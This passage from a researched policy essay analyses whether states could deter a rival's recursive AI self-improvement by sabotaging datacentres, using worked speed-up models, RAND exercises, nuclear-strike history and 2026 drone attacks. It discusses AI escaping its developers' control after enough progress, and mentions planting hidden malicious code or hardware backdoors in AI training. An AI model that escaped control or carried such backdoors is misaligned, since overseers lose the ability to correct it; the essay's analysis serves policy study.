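According to Lorica, just measuring a project's speed took a small team 11 weeks in METR's assessment. The team reviewed internal performance data for released and unreleased models, figures on staff and computing power, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. Its estimate still covered a wide range. A foreign intelligence agency would have to steal most of this material and could hardly count on finishing sooner.

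Once analysts have an answer, leaders have to decide what to do about it. RAND has rehearsed this stage in *Two Moonshots*, a crisis exercise that Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) describe in *Infinite Potential*. A facilitator playing the US National Security Advisor led each session, and the participants recommended a course of action for the president. The exercise had two turns:

1. American intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to reach AGI within 12 months.
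2. A leading American AI company says that it has crossed a performance threshold it considers to be AGI, and asks the government for direct support.

RAND ran the scenario six times as part of a larger series. Girven, writing for RAND, says the series involved policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders in two-hour sessions. It had reached 52 sessions and more than 1,400 player hours, an average of 13 or 14 players a session.

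The participants' advice depended on how much time they thought the government had, which depended on what they took "AGI" to mean. Those who thought AGI would give the first country to develop it a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response, which would have required the government to bypass its usual procedures. They were also more willing to consider measures that could destabilise relations with China in a crisis. Participants who worried more about safety were prepared to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing.

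The groups also had trouble judging whether China's 12-month schedule was realistic and whether the company's claim was true. They wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether being first would give a country a durable advantage.

This is modest evidence, because players in a two-hour session can recommend an attack or a negotiation without having to organise either, and advice to an American president reveals little about how Beijing would decide. But the exercise suggests that response time isn't fixed. A government that believes it has little time will skip steps to respond faster, and may skip the ones that would have caught a mistake.

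Preparation is a safer way to save time. Delaney recommends that people who favour MAIM draw up contingency plans, so that leaders have better options if they suddenly decide to halt a rival's project. That would shorten the last stages of a response, but it wouldn't help analysts recognise a recursion.

### The speeds at which sabotage can deter

An example with invented numbers shows how these quantities fit together. Suppose dominance requires *K* = 60 months of ordinary progress after the leader's recursion begins, and that sabotage is useless from then on. Suppose also that the rival could detect the first signs on the day the recursion starts. At a constant speed-up of *s*, the window in months is:

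*W* = *K* / *s*

Suppose the rival takes *R* = 5 months to respond. It might need one month to notice the project, two and a half to assess it (about as long as METR took), and six weeks to decide and act. The rival responds in time only if 60 / *s* is more than 5, so *s* must stay below 12.

A recursion can also be too slow to provoke an attack. Suppose the rival will risk one only over a capability gap of *G* = 24 months. The gap peaks at *s* × *L*, where *L* is the time lead, so a six-month lead becomes alarming enough only if *s* is above 4. Putting the two limits together, the threat of sabotage can deter only when:

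*G* / *L* < *s* < *K* / *R*

With a six-month lead, *s* therefore has to be between 4 and 12. With a two-month lead, it would have to be both above and below 12, so any recursion fast enough to alarm the rival would also be too fast for the rival to stop.

This puts numbers on Delaney's trade-off, in which takeoff must be neither too fast nor too slow. Takeoff is too fast if the speed-up is above *K* / *R* and too slow if it is below *G* / *L*. Between those limits, the leader in this example takes five to 15 months to reach dominance. If takeoff lasted two and a half years, the speed-up would be only 2, and a six-month lead would never grow beyond 12 months of progress. When the lead is this small, takeoffs at the longer end of Delaney's middle range of months to years may therefore be too slow to provoke sabotage.

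The upper limit of 12 is generous, because it assumes that the rival begins to respond on the first day, when it is still only six months behind. If it waits until the gap reaches 24 months, it has to fit the whole five-month response into what is left of the window:

| Time lead (*L*) | Speed-ups that work if the rival responds from the first day | Speed-ups that work if it waits for a 24-month gap |
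|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2 to 12 | 2 to about 9 |
| 8 months | 3 to 12 | 3 to about 8 |
| 6 months | 4 to 12 | 4 to about 8 |
| 4 months | 6 to 12 | 6 to about 7 |
| 2 months | None | None |

The range is fairly wide for the eight-month lead that CAISI measured, but there is no range for the two-month lead that DeepSeek's own results imply. The values of *K*, *G* and *R* are made up, and other values would give other limits. If the leader could secure its datacentres after only 20 months of progress, the upper limit would fall from 12 to 4, and there would be no range for a six-month lead either. If a well-prepared rival could respond in two months, the upper limit would rise to 30.

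The example also defines dominance as a level of capability that the leader reaches, regardless of how capable its rival is by then. If dominance instead required a 60-month gap, a six-month lead would become that large only with a speed-up of 10 or more. With a speed-up between 4 and 10, the rival would be frightened enough to attack a project that would not give the leader dominance.

A real recursion would probably speed up gradually rather than start at full pace. Suppose the leader starts at twice the ordinary pace, roughly METR's estimate for Anthropic, and its pace doubles every three months. It would make six months of ordinary progress in the first three months, 12 in the next three and 24 in the three after that. Its total would reach 60 months of ordinary progress a little over ten months after the start.

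A rival that has ten months and needs five to respond must start no later than about five months in. With a six-month time lead, the gap at that point is only about 15 months. If the rival waits for a gap of 24 months, it starts seven months in and has only about three left. A gradual start lengthens the window mostly by adding months in which little seems wrong, and a government would have to use those months to prepare an attack on a project that didn't yet look decisive.

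Arnold worries that a sudden breakthrough could push *s* past the upper limit without any build-up. Delaney accepts that a large algorithmic breakthrough could catch China unawares, but he would find it surprising because progress has been so steady. METR's findings have slightly weakened this argument since he wrote, because Anthropic's pace roughly doubled and the forecasters who had studied the question most closely didn't expect it.

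### The fear of lost control

The lower limit on speed exists because a rival that fears domination can tolerate a small gap. A rival that mainly fears a loss of control has reason to act whatever the lead, so only the upper limit remains:

*s* < *K* / *R*

In the example, a rival can then deter even a two-month lead at any speed-up below 12. This is the best case for MAIM in a close race, because it doesn't require the gap to grow large enough to frighten anyone.

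But *K* is now the progress the leader can make before its AI escapes control, and the AI might escape well before the leader could dominate anyone. If it escapes after 20 months of progress, a rival that needs five months to respond can succeed only if the speed-up is below 4. The fear of lost control therefore gives rivals a reason to act when the speed-up and the lead are smaller, but they may also face an earlier deadline. That fear would help most if rivals agreed to act on early warning signs, before a recursion was fully under way, when the evidence of danger would be weakest.

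### A waiting period

Slowing the leader would give its rivals more time to respond. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes American legislation with a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve future models. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment and may extend it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

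Critics disagree about how much delay this pledge would cause. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, imagines six more generations of models, each with its own 14-day wait, for a total of 84 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the AI Futures Project's takeoff model and found that the same 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait by 126. The total delay is less than the sum of the waits because researchers keep working during each wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse.

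The effect of a delay on a would-be saboteur depends on where in the takeoff it falls. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The first two months come before the recursion begins, so they give a rival more time to prepare. The remaining one and a half to three months lengthen the window between the two milestones.

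In the worked example, an extra month and a half would raise the highest speed-up at which a five-month response succeeds from 12 to about 17, and an extra three months would raise it to 30. By Lifland's estimates, Anthropic's 14-day wait would lengthen the window by about two weeks, which would raise the limit only to about 13. These figures combine uncertain forecasts with invented numbers, so they give only a sense of scale. A wait of two or three months would mainly help a rival that is already nearly fast enough.

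The wait would also shrink the American lead if China didn't wait too. A smaller lead would make an attack less likely, because the gap might never become alarming, but it would make the rule harder to keep. Amodei opposes a pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build AI first, and an American government that saw its lead disappearing would be under pressure to shorten the wait. Lifland thinks making the risks of AI very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require an agreement with China.

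Anthropic has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei called this "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Lifland's model suggests that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, since the company's other research continues, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. According to The Straits Times, the delay helped Anthropic find and fix more than 18,000 security problems. A foreign government that relies on weak security to follow the company's work could easily lose more time from reduced visibility than it gains from the delay.

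A rival could count on a waiting period only if it could check that companies were complying. Amodei's plan would put independent evaluators inside American companies, with roughly the access employees have, but China would have nobody there. Unless the US government shared the evaluators' findings and China believed them, Chinese planners would have to assume that a company had started using its new model to develop a successor the day the new model was finished.

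## Whether sabotage would close the gap

A rival that responds in time must still do enough damage to close the gap, and the further behind it is, the more damage that takes. If an attack stops the leader for two months and the rival needs six to catch up, the leader will still be four months ahead when it resumes work.

### What a delay does to a lead

Suppose the leader is *L* months ahead, and an attack halts its progress for *d* months while the follower keeps working. The follower spends those months covering ground that the leader has already covered, so:

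time lead after the attack = *L* − *d*

The lead disappears only if *d* is at least *L*. If *d* is greater than *L*, the rival takes the lead. An attack that slows the leader without stopping it has a similar effect, since a project that runs at half speed for a year loses six months.

Delaney counts China as carrying out the threat only if its attacks delay American AI development by at least six months. A six-month delay may or may not close the gap, because estimates of the American lead differ so much. The largest is based on computing power instead of test scores. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an essay on Scott Alexander's blog, puts the American advantage in computing power at ten to one and equates that with a lead of one to two years.

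| Basis for the estimate | American lead | After a six-month halt | Peak gap if both sides later speed up tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own test results | 2 months | China leads by 4 months | 40 months, in China's favour |
| Wildeford and Delaney, 2025 | 6 months | No lead | None |
| CAISI's tests | 8 months | 2 months | 20 months |
| Computing power | 12 to 24 months | 6 to 18 months | 60 to 180 months |

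If the United States leads by eight months, as CAISI estimates, a six-month halt would not erase the lead, but it would greatly reduce the peak gap, because a recursion multiplies whatever lead is left. Each month of delay before a tenfold recursion takes ten months off the peak gap, so the peak would fall from 80 months to 20. That would be just enough for a follower that could tolerate any gap under 24 months, as in the earlier worked example. If the lead is two months, the same attack would put China four months ahead and give the United States the motive for sabotage that China had before.

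The attacker's task gets harder once a recursion is under way. Suppose the leader is six months ahead, a recursion makes progress ten times faster, and the attack comes two months after the leader's recursion begins. By then the leader has made 20 months of progress at the ordinary pace, and the follower is still four months short of starting its own recursion, so the gap is 24 months. A six-month halt closes it only if the follower starts a recursion as soon as it can, after four months at the ordinary pace, and runs it for the remaining two. A follower that refrains from a recursion would still be 18 months behind after six months, and would have to keep the leader shut down for two years to catch up. A government that attacked because it thought any recursion too dangerous would therefore need the two-year halt.

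The formula also holds only if nothing slows the follower. If the victim strikes back and delays the follower by *e* months, the lead becomes *L* − *d* + *e*, so an exchange that delays both sides by six months leaves the lead unchanged. Damage to the world's chip supply would also slow both sides, because Chinese companies rent a great deal of foreign computing power, so its effects on the lead would partly cancel out. If an attack stops the leading American company while another American company is only a month behind it, the United States loses one month, however long the first company is out of action.

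### Why sabotage might work

Large AI projects are vulnerable to sabotage. Delaney says computing power is currently very centralised and relatively easy to sabotage or destroy. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI*, find it plausible that a determined state could halt work at a particular datacentre almost instantly. Hendrycks and Khoja add that the supply of advanced chips is fragile and that it is difficult to put so much hot machinery underground.

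The United States might try to keep training models in hardened underground datacentres or across many sites. Delaney argues that this would take a lot of time, effort and money, and that China could catch up in the meantime. The months the leader spends making these changes count towards *d* even if no attack reaches the new sites.

An attacker might also make the leader distrust its own models. Delaney suggests that China could plant hidden malicious code in American training runs, or just claim that it had. The bluff would take almost no effort, and the developer would have to search for a flaw that might not exist. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that some hardware components could also bring Chinese backdoors into the datacentres. It adds that the ways to reduce this risk all involve hard trade-offs.

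Distrust would do more to keep AI out of the armed forces than to stop research. A general would want to be very sure of a model before giving it control of weapons, but a company might let a doubtful model propose experiments as long as the company checked the results. This kind of sabotage could therefore prevent a decisive advantage without narrowing the lead in capability. It would do little to reassure a rival worried about losing control of AI, since a model that has been tampered with is presumably less safe.

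### Why it might only delay

Stopping a datacentre is much easier than stopping a programme. David Abecassis points out in an essay for MIRI that developers track a model's performance closely during its main training, so they would probably notice interference before it finished. They could then go back to the last good saved copy. They would lose the work done since that copy and the time spent finding the problem.

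Attacks on hardware would have difficulty reaching enough of a rival's AI chips, because the chips differ in make, location and operator. Abecassis expects defenders to recognise an attack spreading between chips and stop it before it gets far, if necessary by switching off the power. Wildeford and Delaney add that a developer can rebuild a destroyed datacentre or move its training elsewhere. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues think a thorough attack would have to hit hundreds of targets in the other country, and that neither the United States nor China could do this without nuclear weapons.

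Partial damage may delay research very little. Suppose a company uses half its chips for research and half to serve customers. If an attack destroys half of each, the company can switch all the surviving chips to research and continue at its old pace. It would lose its customers and most of its income, so it would probably need government money. A government that believed it was in a race for superintelligence might well provide that money.

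New chips also replace the lost ones. Suppose a country's stock of computing power doubles every year, and an attack destroys 90 per cent of it without affecting chip deliveries. Over the next year the country receives new chips equal to the whole original stock, so with the surviving 10 per cent it regains its old level after about 11 months. If the attack destroys half the stock, recovery takes seven months. The loss of chips delays research by at most this long, because research continues at a reduced pace in the meantime.

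Sabotage would probably erase an eight-month lead only if it destroyed nearly all of the chips. The supply chain matters so much to the case for sabotage because cutting off deliveries would make the damage last much longer. But an attack on chip factories doesn't affect the chips already in place, so it works best years before a recursion, when a government has the least evidence that it needs to attack.

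An attack on computers leaves the researchers and most of their knowledge intact. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that better algorithms and chips don't depend on large clusters in particular places, and that developers will eventually be able to pass today's frontier without big datacentres. They therefore find it implausible that deterrence could halt AI permanently, although it could delay the most advanced systems for a while. Ruining a single training run might achieve as little as Anthropic's six-week training delay, which Lifland estimates postponed dangerous capabilities by only a few days.

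Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that few cyberattacks have had a very large impact, even in conflicts involving the states best at them, and that severely damaging a chosen target seems especially hard. Delaney thinks a nuclear attack designed to destroy electronics across the United States could set AI back by years. That is probably the surest way to get a large *d*, but only a desperate government would consider it.

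### Attacks on nuclear programmes

States have more experience of attacking nuclear programmes, which also rely on expensive, specialised equipment at a small number of sites.

Israel's raid on the Osirak reactor in 1981 destroyed the reactor but did not end Iraq's nuclear ambitions. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded that the raid prompted Iraq to begin a secret weapons programme. Israel gained time, because losing the reactor forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. But ten years later Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb, and it took the Gulf War and the inspections that followed to end the programme. Israel had more success with its 2007 strike on a reactor in Syria, which never rebuilt it.

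Abecassis writes that Stuxnet, the proposal's model for covert sabotage, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have hit. The Obama administration estimated internally that the attack set Iran back 18 months to two years. Sceptics replied that Iran soon replaced the broken machines and that its output of enriched uranium kept rising.

In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's main enrichment sites, one of them deep under a mountain. According to an early American intelligence assessment, the strikes delayed Iran's nuclear program by a few months. The Pentagon later put the delay at one to two years. Outsiders had trouble determining the actual delay because Iran suspended cooperation with international inspectors, who could no longer account for its most highly enriched uranium. By March 2026 the United States and Israel were at war with Iran again.

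A delay of one or two years would erase any American lead that CAISI or Epoch AI has measured, but a delay of a few months might not. The attackers in these cases also had an easier goal than a follower in an AI race, which needs a delay at least as long as its lag to catch up. Israel almost certainly had nuclear weapons already, so it wasn't trying to overtake Iraq or Iran, and any delay helped it.

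After they were attacked, Iraq hid its new programme and Iran became harder to inspect. If an AI developer reacted the same way, its rival would have less warning the next time and would have to attack again on weaker evidence. A datacentre is harder to hide than centrifuges, though, because it uses more electricity and gives off more heat.

### Datacentres under attack in 2026

Drones and missiles struck datacentres in two wars in 2026. In March, early in the war with Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon datacentres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain. According to Connor Martin's *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, the attacks also interrupted power and set off fire-suppression systems, which caused water damage. Amazon concluded in September that it could not recover data stored only at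 two of the sites, but most customers had resumed work in other regions by using backups or copying data they could still reach.

The buildings took much longer to recover than the customers did. More than six months after the attack, a site in Abu Dhabi and another in Bahrain were still mostly offline, and Amazon had given no date for finishing the repairs, according to MSN's *The Gulf’s AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026).

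In October, Ukrainian drones put three datacentres belonging to the Russian internet company Yandex out of action, in retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukrainian datacentres. Russians had trouble sending emails, making payments and finding their way around cities. Martin expects the attack to set back Russian AI too, because the sites housed Yandex's three supercomputers, which run on American chips that Russia can't easily replace. Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia* reports that drones that month knocked out several parts of the country's largest datacentre, a 63-megawatt campus in Kaluga. On 19 October a Russian missile destroyed the equipment at a Ukrainian datacentre owned by the telecoms company Datagroup, which said it could not restore the site (The New Voice of Ukraine, *Overnight Russian missile strike destroys major telecom data center*, 2026).

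These attacks show that fairly cheap weapons can disable a datacentre for more than six months, which is roughly the length of the American lead. They are weaker evidence that sabotage could halt a leading AI project. Russia's largest site has less than a third of the capacity that Epoch AI measured at Google's datacentre in Omaha, and Martin expects the losses to have minimal effect on the global AI race because Russia is years behind. Ukraine and Iran were also at war already and had targets within range of their drones, while China would have to strike across the Pacific or operate inside the United States.

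Amazon's customers could move because there was spare capacity elsewhere. An AI developer that lost its biggest cluster would still have saved copies of its model, but it might have nowhere to run them at the same scale. It would have to take chips from customers or other companies. Saved copies therefore protect a developer much better against a spoiled training run than against the loss of its hardware.

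Attacks may also delay planned datacentres. The Emirates had announced a five-gigawatt complex with OpenAI as its first tenant, but MSN reported in September that the deal appeared to have stalled and that OpenAI still hadn't signed a lease. Investors who expect drone attacks will ask for better protection or build elsewhere. This caution might slow a rival more than the damage itself, though the effect would fade if the rival's government paid for the buildings and insured them.

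### What happened in tabletop exercises

Abecassis reports that in two role-playing exercises, one of them based on *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret. Both projects continued, but more slowly. He hadn't come across a game in which unrestricted spying, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halted AI development.

The American and Chinese teams behaved much as a simple model would predict. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* starts with a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each side does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does. In the model, the two countries would grow fastest if they cooperated, but the dominant outcome is mutual sabotage. This helps explain why both teams might attack, but not how much they would gain from it.

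Mutual sabotage that slows both sides equally doesn't narrow the capability gap. Suppose the leader is six months of ordinary progress ahead, and each side's attacks cut the other's pace in half. The gap is still six months of progress, but the follower now needs a year to cover it. A recursion would also take twice as long, which would give governments more time to notice it, negotiate or attack again.

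Abecassis calls this "obviously a limited sample" and gives no count of the games. A more basic weakness is that the organisers of such a game have to decide how much damage each attack does, because no one knows. If they assume that a cyberattack delays a project by a few weeks, the players will find that cyberattacks don't stop it. So the games are better evidence of what people try than of whether their attempts would work.

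In the game Intelligence Rising, teams usually represent technology companies and governments, such as those of China and the United States. Governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes went beyond secret methods and used military force to stop the leader from deploying very powerful AI, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). The game's developers said this concern had been growing.

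### Theft as another way to narrow a gap

If the follower steals a model that the leader finished *m* months ago and can run it immediately, the leader's time lead falls to *m* months. Stealing a two-month-old model would cut an eight-month lead to two months, as much as halting the leader for six months would, without destroying anything.

Theft is probably also easier than a six-month halt. Wildeford and Delaney wrote in 2025 that China could very likely steal a model if it wanted to. *America's Superintelligence Project* judged that the leading American laboratories were far from able to resist a high-priority attack by a hostile state, citing insiders and gaps in computer and building security. *Against racing to AGI* mentions distillation as a less ambitious way to take away much of a leader's advantage.

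But the copy goes out of date, and quickly during a recursion. If the leader is working at ten times the ordinary pace, a model stolen a month ago is ten months of ordinary progress behind the newest one. To stay close, the follower would have to keep stealing or use the copy to start a recursion of its own. It also can't easily combine theft with sabotage, because an attack the leader notices will lead to tighter security and may close the route the thieves were using.

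American policy proposals aim to close that route anyway. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that defence and intelligence bodies work with CAISI on security guidelines to protect models from theft, and test them in a government facility. It also wants the government to help companies counter distillation by foreign rivals. If these measures worked, a follower would lose its least violent way to keep up, and sabotage would become more attractive.

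### Whether to protect AI projects

If sabotage would only delay a project, its owner may prefer to shorten the delay. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to leave their projects exposed to sabotage instead. In the comments under Wildeford and Delaney's article, the defender of MAIM extends this idea, suggesting that as AI comes to need less concentrated computing power, states that value the standoff might agree to keep their chips concentrated anyway so that each could still disable the other's projects.

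Mazarr recommends the opposite in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He wants the United States to conceal and disperse parts of its AI industry, defend and harden them, and build spare capacity, so that no rival could expect to gain from attacking first. He also wants the United States and China to formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026) develop a similar idea for RAND in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They argue for a more resilient AI industry and for the means to counter new weapons that a rival develops with AI. The strategy's priority is to avoid disaster however the race turns out and to leave leaders as many options as possible. It would not try to win the race or limit the pace of AI. Karl Mueller also co-wrote the earlier critique of MAIM with Rehman and Mazarr.

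Both camps appeal to the Cold War. Mazarr thinks MAIM reverses its logic, because peace depended on neither side being able to gain from a first strike, and MAIM would keep both sides permanently ready to make one. Hendrycks and colleagues can answer that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty kept the peace by limiting protection. The two arguments concern the protection of different things. Under mutual assured destruction, each side protected the weapons it would retaliate with and left its cities exposed. A datacentre could resemble either those weapons or a missile defence at different times. If a country needs it to defend itself, it resembles the weapons, and protecting it is stabilising. If it may soon produce a means of disarming the other side, it resembles a missile defence, and a rival will want to stop it before it is finished.

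Protection would slow the leader and reduce its lead. In a simple calculation, a state that sees an even chance of a six-month halt expects to lose three months, so it gains from measures that would certainly prevent the halt if they delay its progress by less than that. Delaney therefore advises those who want the United States to race to harden datacentres in advance and invest in training across many sites, and those who favour MAIM to keep datacentres remote and easy to sabotage with little loss of life.

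Better protection against hackers could at first make the standoff more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* warns that, combined with better surveillance, it could leave missile strikes as the only threat. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think leading AI projects may be able to use so many AI systems to fix software flaws that even a powerful state couldn't break in. They describe a state that fires on a datacentre because it wrongly believes a rival is training its most advanced model there, perhaps after the rival has begun to hide its work. Such a strike could lead to nuclear war.

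The danger arises even if cyberattacks still work for some states. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a single rival that has no workable form of covert sabotage, or whose attacks can't do enough damage, may see few other ways to survive. Russia might be in this position well before China.

Companies are likely to secure their software before they disperse their datacentres, because fixing software is quicker and they have commercial reasons to do it. Mazarr's resilient industry would need both. Until the datacentres were dispersed, they would remain vulnerable to missiles, while rivals lost their quieter options for sabotage. If the United States eventually made its projects safe from every attack, no foreign government could stop a project that was losing control of its AI.

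## Whether a rival would attack and whether the threat is believed

A government that can sabotage a rival's project may still choose not to, because attacking a nuclear power could harm it more than falling behind would. Political scientists have a well-developed theory of when states attack to stop a rival's rise. They worked it out for armies and nuclear programmes, but it applies to AI with few changes.

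### Why states fight preventive wars

James Fearon set out the basic puzzle in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War destroys lives and wealth, so two states should nearly always be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. Suppose they are disputing something worth 1. State A would win a war with probability *p*, and the war would do damage worth *a* to A and *b* to B. A prefers any settlement that gives it more than *p* − *a*, and B prefers any that gives A less than *p* + *b*. If A has a 60 per cent chance of winning and the war would do damage worth 0.1 to each side, both do better with any settlement that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7.

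Fearon gave two main reasons why states fight even when a settlement would suit them both. They may misjudge each other's strength, since each has private information and a motive to bluff. Or they may know what that settlement is but not trust each other to keep to it, which is how preventive wars arise.

Suppose a declining state and a rising state each have an even chance of winning a war today, but next year the rising state's chance will be 90 per cent. If war again costs each side 0.1 of the prize, the declining state can expect 0.4 from fighting now. Next year it could get at most 0.2, because the rising state could expect 0.8 from a war and would accept no less. So the declining state attacks. Both states would have done better to split the prize equally and permanently. The rising state would promise to do so, but a year later it would have no reason to keep its word.

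In this example, the declining state attacks when:

fall in its chance of victory > *a* + *b*

Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) generalised the point, showing that a large, rapid shift in power can cause a war even when both sides know everything about each other's strength. The shift has to be rapid. If the declining state's chance of victory fell by the same 40 percentage points over eight years, it would lose only five points a year, which is less than the costs of war, so it would do better to accept a slightly worse settlement each year than to fight. In AI, a gap that stays at six months is the slow case, and a recursion that widens it to five years is the fast one.

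The rule also shows why nuclear powers so rarely fight each other. A state's chance of victory can't fall by more than 100 percentage points, so if a war would do the two sides more combined damage than the whole prize is worth, no shift in power justifies it. A preventive attack on a nuclear power makes sense only if the attacker expects to keep the fighting limited, or thinks that waiting would be about as bad as a nuclear war. Covert sabotage is tempting because it seems to offer a way to keep the fighting limited.

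### Secret programmes and mistaken attacks

Powell's theory assumes that both sides can see the shift coming. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro dropped that assumption in *Known Unknowns* (2014), which treats a shift in power as something a state chooses to cause by building weapons. If a rival would see a weapons programme and would rather fight than let it succeed, the state doesn't start one, and peace holds. This is very close to the standoff that Hendrycks and Khoja want, so MAIM has respectable theoretical support when projects are visible.

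When the rival can't see the programme, the state may try to finish it in secret and reveal it only then. The rival knows this, so it may attack without conclusive evidence. Debs and Monteiro's example is the United States, which invaded Iraq in 2003 but did not find the weapons of mass destruction that had been its main justification.

They conclude that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely states are to wage it against countries that aren't arming. A simple example shows why. Suppose a state loses 5 by attacking and 100 if its rival's secret project succeeds, and an attack works half the time. Attacking is worthwhile if the chance that the rival is racing is above 10 per cent, since 5 / (0.5 × 100) = 0.1. If the state has no information about the project, the rival will tend to race 10 per cent of the time. Racing more often would be pointless because the state would be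 certain to attack, while if the rival raced less often, the state wouldn't attack and racing would be safe.

At that point, nine out of ten attacks hit a country that isn't racing. If attacks always worked, the figure would settle at 5 per cent, and 19 out of 20 attacks would hit a country that isn't racing. Better sabotage deters more secret projects, but it also makes attackers willing to act on weaker evidence. Real governments have some information and would do better, but they would need good information to avoid the problem altogether.

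### The study by Burdette and Demelash

Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND applied the theory to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025), they developed a framework of variables and used it to analyse three scenarios. They concluded that war is unlikely in absolute terms, but more likely to be fought to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. Another version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, extends the comparison from wars to preventive attacks in general.

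The framework has four variables, which Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes from the study:

- the kind of shift in power that the attacker expects
- how well different preventive strategies would work
- what those strategies would cost
- whether the attacker thinks that conflict with its rival is inevitable, including a conflict in which the stronger rival makes excessive demands.

The risk of an attack is highest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be fast and the first country's advantage to last. The risk falls if AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, because a state that is behind has time to catch up. In the most dangerous case in Burdette and Demelash's study, leaders might attack because they believe both that AGI will leave them at the mercy of enemies committed to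 their destruction and that force can prevent this without a general war.

An attack requires both beliefs. A government that is terrified of a rival's AI but expects any attack to end in nuclear war will probably hold back. So will one that could attack at little risk but sees AI as an ordinary technology. The study can therefore take AI seriously and still rate war as unlikely.

Clark argues that briefing government leaders on how powerful AI may become prepares them for it but also makes them more likely to attack. The problem is worse for supporters of MAIM. Delaney suggests that anyone who prefers the standoff to an American race should try to make China more aware of the dangers of superintelligence and more worried about them. If this works, China's threat becomes more believable, but China also becomes more willing to carry it out on weak evidence.

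### How mutual the threat would be

Hendrycks and colleagues define MAIM as sabotage by rivals against a state bidding for sole dominance, so the deterrent threat is supposed to come mainly from states that are behind. Burdette and Demelash think the leading state has more reason to attack to preserve a monopoly than trailing states have to prevent one.

Their four variables suggest why:

| Variable | A follower, before anyone has AGI | A leader that already has AGI |
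|---|---|---|
| Expected shift in power | Depends on forecasts that its leaders may not believe | Its leaders have seen the technology work and know what they would lose |
| Effectiveness of an attack | Uncertain, because the leader may recover | Probably higher, because AI can help with hacking and spying |
| Cost of an attack | Nuclear retaliation by a stronger state | Also nuclear retaliation, though better defences might limit the damage |
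| Expected conflict | Fear of what the leader will do | Fear of what the follower will do once it catches up |

The second column is an inference. A leader also has a good alternative to attacking, which is to keep improving its own AI. But in *AI 2027*, the American government orders the first serious cyberattacks even though it is ahead.

Under mutual assured destruction, each side could destroy the other at any time, so the threats restrained both. Threats of sabotage are mutual only while the two sides are fairly close in AI capability. If one gets well ahead, its power to sabotage grows while its rival's may shrink. Sabotage would then help the leader secure a monopoly, which is the outcome it was meant to prevent. The leader could even use MAIM to justify its attacks by calling the follower's project reckless.

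The threat can also be one-sided in the other direction. Russia could attack American datacentres, but it has no leading AI project for the United States to attack in return, so an American government would have to deter Russia by other means.

### Seven features of nuclear deterrence

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence work and argue that deterrence by sabotage lacks most of them. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this judges MAIM by the wrong standard, because it relies on prevention and not on retaliation. The reply deals with some of the features better than others:

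| Nuclear deterrence | AI, according to Wildeford and Delaney | Does the reply help? |
|---|---|---|
| A nuclear attack is an unmistakable red line | No development is equally clear | No, because a state still has to decide when to attack |
| States can see an attack coming | Rivals could hide projects, and might misjudge those they could see | No |
| The victim knows who attacked | AI could imitate another country's hackers or act without a clear operator | Yes |
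| The force for retaliation survives a first strike | Unclear, since nobody knows what an AI attack could do | Yes, if the saboteur acts early enough |
| Retaliation almost certainly succeeds | Sabotage might fail or cause only a delay | No |
| States can keep control of the weapons | AI might escape control | No, though this gives rivals another motive |
| Both sides understand the situation | Few governments think in these terms yet | No |

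Nuclear retaliation comes after an attack, so the retaliating state needs weapons that survive and has to know whom to punish. A saboteur acts before its rival has attacked, so it can pick its own target and its forces are still intact. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this with American efforts to hold back Iran's nuclear programme, which never depended on Iran striking first. They add that mutual assured destruction succeeded even though its assumptions never fully held.

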